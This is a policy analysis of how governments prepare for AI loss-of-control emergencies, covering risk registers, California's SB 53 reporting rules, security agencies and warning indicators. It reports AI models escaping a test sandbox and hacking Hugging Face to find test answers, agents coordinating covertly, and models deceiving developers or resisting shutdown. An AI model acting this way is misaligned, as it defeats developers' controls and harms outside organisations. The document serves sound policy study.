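Without a scenario, planners have nothing definite to rehearse. A planning assumption is a condition that everyone agrees to prepare for, such as half the population falling ill. A hospital can use that figure to work out how many nurses might be absent. For loss of control, the equivalent might be that an AI agent is running on 10,000 rented servers in six countries, that nobody notices for two days, and that its developer can't shut it down remotely. These numbers are invented too, but a ministry could learn a lot by planning a response to this scenario, for example that it has no telephone number for the server companies.

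Preparing for the consequences that different emergencies share is not enough for incidents involving AI agents. Repair crews can restore power after a storm because the storm has passed, but an AI agent could still be active during the repairs and could be reading the crews' messages. The Cabinet Office acknowledged part of this problem in October, when it warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

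Uncertainty hasn't kept other risks out of the register. Planners have scored disease X without knowing which pathogen will cause it, though they can draw on evidence from past pandemics. A closer parallel to AI risk is the entry for a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies, because no country has ever fought a nuclear war by mistake. Planners can also express uncertainty by giving a range. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the likelihood for a digital outage runs from 1% to above 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. The government wrote that scenario even though such wide ranges make it a weak forecast.

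Two incidents in the summer of 2026 fit the government's definition of an acute risk, which is a discrete event with a beginning and an end. Narayan told Parliament in September that an AI agent had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In the other case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through a channel nobody intended them to have.

These incidents were also small, and would barely score on the register's scale. All of them started in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan thought that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents make it easier to write a plausible scenario, but they provide little evidence of how likely a disaster is.

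The government labels AI a chronic risk, but it is also spending money to prepare for sudden emergencies. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on biological risks from AI and one to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. By October it was still developing its plans for what to do when agents cause serious harm, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

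The government could resolve the dispute by treating AI as it treats climate change, which it classes as chronic, with separate acute entries for floods and heatwaves. It also classes antimicrobial resistance as chronic and disease outbreaks as acute. AI could stay in the chronic analysis while the register included one loss-of-control scenario with a wide range of likelihoods. The case for the chronic label is a good reason not to reduce all of AI risk to one emergency scenario, but a weaker reason to leave out such a scenario altogether.

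### How much an entry achieves

Listing a risk as acute doesn't guarantee that anyone prepares for it. Severe space weather, in which eruptions from the sun can disrupt satellites and electricity networks, is listed as acute. Yet the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government didn't fully understand how different sectors planned to respond, and that officials had done little to test the plans with exercises.

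Businesses often ignore the register. The BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, reports that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers to look for emerging risks. In its survey, 3.4% of respondents named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern, although the register ranks a pandemic among the most severe risks.

An entry might also be too narrow. In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee criticised British plans because they deal with one emergency at a time, when several could happen together or set each other off. An AI agent loose in shared software could cause linked emergencies of this kind. The register already includes some linked scenarios, and Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, said that the government encourages policymakers to look for linked and compound risks at every update.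 A loss-of-control scenario would probably be more useful as a linked scenario than as a failure in a single sector.

The £115 million is evidence against this, since ministers funded an incident response without a public entry to justify it. An entry would mainly help organisations outside central government, such as councils, hospitals and water companies, which can't see the AI Risk Register and have no official scenario to plan from. Officials needn't wait for a new edition of the underlying assessment to add one. The UK government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) says they can now update risks in the classified version as often as the evidence requires.

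## Emergency offices: incident reports, plans and drills

Emergency managers write and rehearse plans before a disaster, coordinate the police, hospitals, utilities and other responders during it, and organise the recovery. They seldom fight fires or treat patients. Much of the American method comes from California, where fire services devised a single command structure after crews from different agencies struggled to work together during the 1970 wildfires. Responders across the country now use it for floods, chemical spills and other emergencies.

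Different disasters have many of the same consequences, so emergency managers plan more for consequences than for causes and don't have to guess which disaster will come next. Some prevention also works against more than one threat, as when good cyber security at a pumping station keeps out both criminals and stray AI agents. California has more than 1,300 water districts, some of them very small, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is trying to get cyber security help to them, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

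If an AI agent is still active, though, someone also has to contain it. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do once it has happened. He proposes a framework of response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (infrastructure and institutions that reduce the risk of catastrophe). Emergency offices already do a lot of resilience work. To contain an AI system, they would need to hear about the problem quickly and get help from the system's developer, and probably from the companies whose servers it was using.

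### What California requires developers to report

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. The quotations in the table come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Incident | What the act covers | Must someone be hurt? |
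|---|---|---|
| Interference with weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | Yes, at least one person |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, if the property damage is large enough |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes, at least one person |
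| Deception | A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

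The act doesn't define loss of control, but its injury requirement excludes far more cases than any definition would. If an AI agent copied itself onto a rented server and harmed nobody, its developer would have to report it only if the agent had used deception to get past the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Legislators chose this threshold late. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the bill's final stage, lists the changes they made to answer opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also moved the reporting system to Cal OES. In an earlier version, the attorney general would have run it, according to a previous analysis by the same committee. The commentary *What SB 53, California’s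 new AI law, does* says the move made Cal OES "an important governing body for frontier AI", which overstates what the office can do.

### What the office can do with a report

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but this can be the police rather than Cal OES. Cal OES, which would coordinate a wider response, could therefore hear about an emergency two weeks after the police do.

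The 24-hour limit also applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. Read literally, it doesn't cover a model that is out of control and about to injure someone for the first time, unless the model has also deceived its developer or caused a catastrophe. A court might read the act more broadly, and a sensible company would call the police anyway.

The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The act doesn't require the developer to report whether an AI agent is still running, whose servers it is running on, or who can switch it off, though anyone trying to contain the agent would want to know.

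Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and only staff with a specific need may see them. Because they can arrive before anything has gone wrong, they are the closest thing in the act to an early warning.

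Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. It may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The reporting provisions don't give it the power to inspect a laboratory, demand further information or stop a model. The attorney general enforces the penalties.

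The act exempts the incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public-records law, so the public can't obtain them. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies build frontier models, so officials may struggle to describe an incident without revealing which company it involved, and the yearly report could contain very little detail.

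*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the act's main purpose is to gather evidence for later policy. A system for gathering evidence should collect many small incidents and can receive the details later, while a system for handling emergencies can ignore small incidents but must receive reports of severe ones within hours. SB 53 combines the high reporting threshold of an emergency system with the slow deadline of an evidence system, so it doesn't suit either purpose very well.

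### A breach that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The test ran in an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after reasoning that it might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

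KQED says OpenAI didn't have to report the breach because the act covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of test. The act's text is less clear. A deception incident needs no injury, and the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas this one measured hacking. A better argument for OpenAI is that a model can break through its developer's controls without deceiving the developer. The models did improvise a channel for passing information between test runs, but it is unclear whether that was deceptive.

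Officials also read the act narrowly. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that a loss of control would need to be likely to kill or seriously injure 50 people or do a billion dollars of damage. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said that OpenAI had not met the threshold. But the act's entry for loss of control requires only one injury, and its entry for deception requires none. If officials read the act more narrowly than it is written, developers have little reason not to do the same.

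The case also exposed a problem with the 15-day deadline, which starts when the developer discovers the incident. Here the victim, Hugging Face, discovered it first. Hugging Face had no duty to report it, though it could have used the form for the public. Cal OES may review reports made that way but doesn't have to.

Voluntary disclosure worked better. Anthropic learned where to look from OpenAI's published account, much as airlines learn from near-miss reports. It searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had left internet access open, and Anthropic had told the models that they had none. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' accounts were probably more useful than anything the act would have produced. But when disclosure is voluntary, outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports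 no incidents has had any.

### What Cal OES has built so far

Cal OES has set up a secure portal where developers can submit incident reports and risk summaries, and the public can report incidents. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the portal belongs to the office's cyber security centre. By August 2026 the centre had briefed developers on their duties and was writing procedures for handling reports. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived, Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, and gave no number.

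California assigned AI incidents to an emergency office, which passed them to its cyber centre. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, the centre's legal mandate is to warn of cyber attacks, coordinate information sharing, and assess risks to critical infrastructure and computer networks. This mandate may have affected what its staff noticed. Snow briefed legislators in detail on intrusions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although he said the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. He stressed that no human had directed any of the intrusions. The attorney general's lawyers might have paid less attention to incidents that broke no reporting rule. But a cyber centre might take less interest in a model that misled its developer without affecting anyone else's network.

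The choice of agency didn't cause the gap in the act, since the attorney general would have had to apply the same definitions. Most of the people involved now want to change the wording. OpenAI asked California in August to expand the act's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, now calls the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, the California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on widening the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

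In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider reporting, verified procedures for shutting models down, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, and in 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. If legislators adopted the new proposals and gave the shutdown power to Cal OES, the office could act on the cause of an AI emergency as well as its consequences.

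### China's plan, speech and guide

China included AI in its emergency planning before California did. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan covers "sudden incidents", which are unexpected events that cause or may cause serious social harm, according to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*. This is much broader than California's list, since an event that may cause harm can qualify before anyone is hurt. The plan governs how the central leadership responds to major emergencies and guides planning in the rest of the country, but it does not require AI companies to report incidents.

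In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China needed systems to warn early of AI risks and respond to emergencies. A speech like this creates no legal duty for companies, but officials treat it as a direction they are expected to act on.

In September 2025 China's national cyber security standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. Of the three documents, only this one is written mainly for companies. It is a recommendation, so ignoring it wouldn't in itself break the law, but regulators could consult it when judging whether a provider had met binding duties under other rules. The guide is about services, so it may not cover a model that escapes during a developer's internal testing, as OpenAI's models did.

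None of the three would have forced a Chinese developer to report an escape like OpenAI's. SB 53 does bind developers, but it covers so few events that it made little difference in July.

### Proposals for preparing

Think tanks have been asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies since at least 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three threats, including loss of control. It drew on counter-terrorism, cyber security and pandemic planning, whose experts prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

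In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues proposed comprehensive emergency protocols for such incidents. They argued that as essential services come to depend on AI, a critical failure in an advanced model could disrupt many of them at once and worsen weaknesses elsewhere. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States could prepare for AI risks without holding back innovation. That argument could appeal to an administration that has ruled out mandatory licensing, because plans and drills don't require companies to delay releases.

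Emergency plans are of limited use without the power to carry them out. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK government lacks emergency powers it would need in an AI crisis. Ministers do have a general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. In principle, such regulations could order a company in Britain to switch off a model.

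However, the general power is a poor substitute for a specific one. Ministers didn't use it even during Covid-19, so nobody knows how well it would work. Officials would have to draft the order during the crisis, possibly while lawyers argued about whether an escaped agent that had not yet done any harm threatened serious damage. The developer might also have no way to find and stop every copy. California's proposal addresses this by having developers build and verify their shutdown procedures in advance. Neither approach would do much to stop a model running on servers abroad.

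### What governments have rehearsed

The US government held its first AI incident exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber security incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to CISA, the federal cyber security agency that ran the exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Both exercises focused on how organisations share information and respond together.

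These government exercises covered AI incidents, though they were built around cyber security. In an ordinary cyber incident, responders can assume that an attacker is using or targeting the AI system, but in July there was no attacker.

A think tank has come closer to rehearsing loss of control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants playing US government departments received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The scenario later added foreign interference, weak points in infrastructure, and signs that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. These additions made the exercise more realistic but gave the players a familiar opponent, so it is harder to know how they would have handled a runaway system by itself. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*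 describes another exercise, in which the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought together public safety officials, including people from the 911 service, to consider AI threats to their own work.

Britain plans to hold a home defence exercise in 2027 to rehearse hybrid attacks, in which a hostile state combines methods such as sabotage, cyber attacks and disinformation. Hospitals will practise coping without power or communications, which should also help them in AI emergencies. But a hostile state has aims, and a government can threaten or negotiate with it. The exercise is unlikely to test whether officials can reach a developer at night, persuade cloud companies to search for copies of an AI agent, or decide whether repair crews can still trust their own AI tools. Officials could rehearse those problems in Britain's separate programme for responding to incidents involving AI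 agents.

When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, safeguards on the leading American models blocked them from processing the attack data, so the company had to use a Chinese model that it could run itself. Nate Gleason, who leads research on infrastructure security at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told California's legislators about this in August. Even a cheap drill might reveal such a problem, and a government could then arrange for responders to have access to suitable models before a real incident.

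### Expertise, timing and the power to convene

Critics of putting emergency offices in charge of AI risk say that the staff know too little about AI. California seems to share this doubt. The governor put the Government Operations Agency in charge of the proposals to strengthen SB 53, with Cal OES in a consulting role. The Government Operations Agency will also set the criteria for approving independent verifiers of AI systems. Cal OES can recruit specialists, though. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

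Emergency managers don't usually need to be experts in the hazard, because they can ask geologists about earthquakes and doctors about epidemics. In an AI emergency, however, the people who best understood the system would often be employees of the company that had lost control of it. Independent specialists can also leave to join AI companies. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one person has moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. An emergency office would need its own arrangements with experts outside the companies, such as those at government testing institutes.

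Critics also say that emergency offices act only after the harm is done. This is largely true of incident reporting under SB 53, but only because the act didn't set a lower threshold for reporting. Planning and drills happen before an emergency, and risk summaries can also arrive before one. However, Cal OES has no power to act on a worrying summary beyond passing it on.

Cal OES has working links with the FBI, federal and state security agencies, infrastructure operators and private security firms. Supporters go too far, however, when they say that only an emergency office can bring every responder together. CISA has also brought government and industry together, and no emergency office needed to convene anyone in July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate and shared what it had learned with the American and British testing institutes.

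The reply is much stronger for an incident whose effects spread beyond computers. If an AI agent disrupted hospitals or a water supply, somebody would have to redirect ambulances, deliver bottled water and decide which repairs came first, and a testing institute can't do that. This is a good reason to involve emergency offices in planning for loss of control, but a weaker reason to put them in charge of preventing it. Emergency offices could start with a list of people to call. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for the public to contact them, but it doesn't require them to give Cal OES the phone number of someone who can shut a model down.

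## National security and cyber security

Security agencies start with the cause of a threat, usually an adversary such as a hostile state, a terrorist group or a criminal gang, and count the harm it could do to the state, its people or its essential services. Emergency managers, by contrast, can plan for a power cut without knowing who or what will cause it. When security agencies assess an AI model, they mainly want to know how much it would help an attacker, for example by finding flaws in software or explaining how to make a nerve agent. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice might hurt more people, but security agencies would leave it to somebody else because it is of little use to an enemy.

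Cyber security is narrower than national security and has its own laws. It covers damage to computer systems or their data. An intrusion or an outage usually triggers action, and most duties fall on the organisations that run the systems. National security agencies mostly gather information and advise ministers, who can act before any harm occurs if they think an adversary has the means and intent to cause it.

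### Tools made for adversaries

Governments developed the main tools of national security to deal with people, but some of them could also help with loss of control.

| Tool | How it works | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Classified testing | Staff with security clearance test what a model could do for an attacker, and keep the results secret | Shows whether a model has the hacking skills it would need to escape, but not whether it would use them |
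| Intelligence warning | Analysts agree in advance which signs to watch for, and raise the alarm as the signs appear | Could give early notice, if developers share their records |
| Export controls | Companies need permission to send certain goods or technology abroad | Can slow foreign developers, but does nothing about models at home |
| Vetting | Officials check people's backgrounds before giving them access to secrets | Keeps out spies and thieves, but doesn't restrain the model |
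| Secure facilities | Guards, locks and isolated computers protect sensitive work | Makes it harder for a thief to get in and for a model to get out |

The American executive order of June 2026 created secret benchmarks for advanced models (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it, to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). The federal government therefore has binding rules on where AI chips may go, but only a voluntary framework for testing the models that American companies train on them.

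Security restrictions can also shut out people who would help. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, which affected Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute had resumed testing by October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The block made some sense as protection for a national asset but very little as protection against loss of control, because a model that escaped from an American company would not be confined to the United States.

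### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The British government announced its change at the Munich Security Conference in February. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name, AI Security Institute, better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes.

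In the letter, Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He mentioned only near the end that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them", but he announced no new team or instruction to deal with risks from the models.

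In a written statement the same day, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the staff had "always focused on". If so, the new name described work the institute was already doing. But the criminal misuse team was new, and the two documents were partly meant to reassure people, so the institute's later work is better evidence of whether its priorities changed.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to look for security flaws and covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and to guard against foreign regulation that might burden American companies. Its new name mentioned innovation where the British institute's mentioned security, but its instructions focused at least as much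 on adversaries. The instructions had no equivalent of Kyle's paragraph about the models themselves, and many officials in 2025 would not have called loss of control a demonstrable risk.

The centre was renamed CAISSI in September 2026. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term, "super intelligence", more aspirational than accurate. The centre's director had resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). Its officials report to a White House office under an informal arrangement, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so the centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department.

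By December 2026 the centre could test models that companies chose to share and help write guidelines and standards, but it had no power to demand a model or delay a release. OpenAI shared what it had learned from the July breach with the centre, so the centre may well be studying loss of control, but outsiders can't check this without published research.

### Did the British institute drop loss of control?

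Britain's AI Safety Institute continued to research alignment and control after it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The research agenda it issued after the renaming covers both alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and control, which means using a model safely even if it might be working against its users. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a consortium that pays outside researchers to work on these problems and was distributing up to £27 million by 2026.

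The strongest evidence is a letter to the prime minister from the directors of the AI Security Institute, dated 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the parliamentary session at which the prime minister read out parts of the letter. The directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They think it highly uncertain how far this could go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. According to The Straits Times, they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

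The institute probably would not have written this letter if it had narrowed its work to terrorists and hackers. The renaming did remove bias and freedom of speech from its work, or at least confirmed that they were not part of it. People who worry about discrimination by AI systems lost more from the change than people who worry about loss of control.

The institute's priorities could still shift. The prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Biber warns about this situation, in which officials can count attacks but not the losses of control they have prevented. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to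 draw a line in the sand* (2026). How the government divides that money will show its priorities better than the institute's name does.

### Britain's measures of October 2026

In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called frontier AI "a question of national security", as Woollacott reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). Most of what he announced was ordinary cyber defence. The government will use frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. Two pilots have already helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Muncaster reports that a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. These measures would also help against a rogue AI agent, which needs a way into a system just as a criminal does.

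Two other measures deal with loss of control more directly. One is a programme to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the government's digital department are developing together. Pairing the NCSC with the institute is sensible because the NCSC knows how to trace an intruder through a network, while the institute has more than a hundred technical experts who study how models behave (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In an incident, the NCSC might find out which machines an agent was using, and the institute might predict what the agent would do when someone began to shut those machines down.

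The other measure concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament. The Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the bill and related rules to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government promised only to consider amendments on loss of control, though some press coverage treated them as settled. Seven weeks later, the prime minister said that the government would pass the bill, but the only amendment his office described was a commitment to review whether the bill should cover government services.

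### What cyber law covers and what it may miss

The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, which run computer systems for other organisations. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, even if nobody had been killed or injured, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Those that broke the rules would face larger fines.

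This approach works well when an AI agent damages an essential service. If an agent disrupted a hospital's records, the hospital would have to report it quickly, probably before anyone knew whether a person was behind it. Including data centres could be even more useful, because an agent that has copied itself has to run on computers somewhere, and the company that owns them may be able to cut it off.

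The bill may do much less about the companies that develop AI models, which the government's summary doesn't list among the organisations to be covered. A developer that owned a large data centre might fall under the rules for data centres, but these are mainly meant to keep the centre secure and working. They would not necessarily require the developer to report that a model had deceived its testers or disabled its monitoring. If a model broke through its developer's controls but got no further, no hospital or water company would be affected and have to report it, even though other developers could learn most from this kind of near miss.

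The government could extend the bill to developers, but it seems to have mainly operators in mind. The Cabinet Office plans to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier", and how the rules defined an incident. She added that a reporting deadline achieves little if nobody notices the incident, citing an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal that took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells monitoring products, so it has an interest in this argument, but she is right that a 24-hour limit can't begin until someone notices the incident.

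Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells security software, wants the government to consider requiring kill switches under the bill. If the duty fell only on operators, a hospital could switch off the agents it was using, but not a copy running elsewhere. Only the developer or the owner of the computers running the copy could do that.

### Do security agencies need an enemy?

Critics of classing AI risk as a security issue argue that people who have spent their careers looking for enemies will overlook accidents. Intelligence analysts study intentions, and a faulty AI system may have none. Investigators look for whoever is responsible, so they may spend the first hours of an incident trying to work out which foreign government caused it. Cyber law often refers to attacks, and a lawyer could argue that an AI agent following a badly written instruction hasn't attacked anybody.

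The American response to the summer's incidents gives this argument some support. In August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies without a human attacker directing them, the White House finalised a framework for testing how well models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are relevant because an agent that escapes may need to be good at hacking. But they measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it will hack without being asked, as those agents did.

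Cyber security has dealt with runaway software since its early days. The first computer emergency response team began work in 1988, after a student's self-copying program spread across the internet much faster than he intended. Responders had to stop the program whatever its author meant to do. Cyber security staff may therefore be better prepared for loss of control over AI than their colleagues in intelligence, who have more reason to care about motive.

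### Applying intelligence warning to AI

One way to answer the critics is to adapt security methods so they don't depend on an enemy. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed using "indications and warning", which intelligence agencies use to track threats before they arrive. An indicator is a sign that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is evidence that it has appeared. Before a war, an indicator might be field hospitals near a border, and a satellite photograph of one would be an indication.

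The proposal has seven indicators for loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is the wrong one in a new situation
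- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less reliable as people keep using and updating it

The last two need no intention, so an analyst using the list properly would look for accidents as well as behaviour that resembles an enemy's. The researchers found that all seven had already appeared in experiments or in real use, and they combined the seven with a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Evidence |
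|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large and hard to contain |

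A shared scale would let ministers and engineers agree beforehand what to do at each level. But it assumes that the most serious incidents happen in real use and the mildest in tests. The July breach began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, and ended inside a real company's systems, which suggests level 2 or higher. The scale would work better if it recorded where an incident began separately from how far it spread.

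Warning also depends on access to the evidence. A spy satellite can photograph a field hospital without permission, but most signs of loss of control are in the records of private companies. An intelligence agency would need developers to share those records, or a legal power to demand them. The researchers expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give analysts time to notice a pattern. If a system instead moved from level 1 to level 5 within hours, the method would be of little help.

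### An incident regime in three phases

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the legal powers that warning methods lack. Ortega classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, because in the worst case each could kill thousands of people within months. Since the United States already has incident-reporting rules for the other three, he uses those rules as models for AI.

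In the first phase, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. In the second phase, the developer would have to tell a government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. In the third phase, the agency could examine the model to find the cause of the incident and require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

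Under Ortega's rules, an incident is any event that makes a developer's claim no longer credible, whether the cause is a spy, a criminal or a programming mistake. Suppose a developer claims that its agent can't copy itself to outside servers, and a customer then finds a copy on one. The developer would have a day to report it, whereas California's law would probably not require a report if the copy had harmed nobody. Ortega based his rules partly on aviation investigation, which works in much the same way.

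The proposal has two gaps. It covers only models that developers have released to the public, so it would not have applied to the July breach, which happened during internal testing. Ortega notes that developers could also write cases for models they use internally, which looks necessary after the events of 2026. He also leaves open which threats a case must address. He mentions loss of control but calls it more speculative than AI-assisted cyber attacks or biological weapons. If the agency didn't require a claim about loss of control, an escape would not weaken the developer's case.

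### Lower standards in the name of security

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection when Britain renamed its AI institute. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could be used to approve frontier models for defence before they were ready. She noted the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and welcomed signs that it might investigate the risks of using these models in defence, such as their vulnerability to cyber attack and the possibility that adversaries could extract sensitive training data. But she wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

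*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) develops the argument using the history of nuclear power. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate risks, while elected representatives and regulators should decide which were acceptable.

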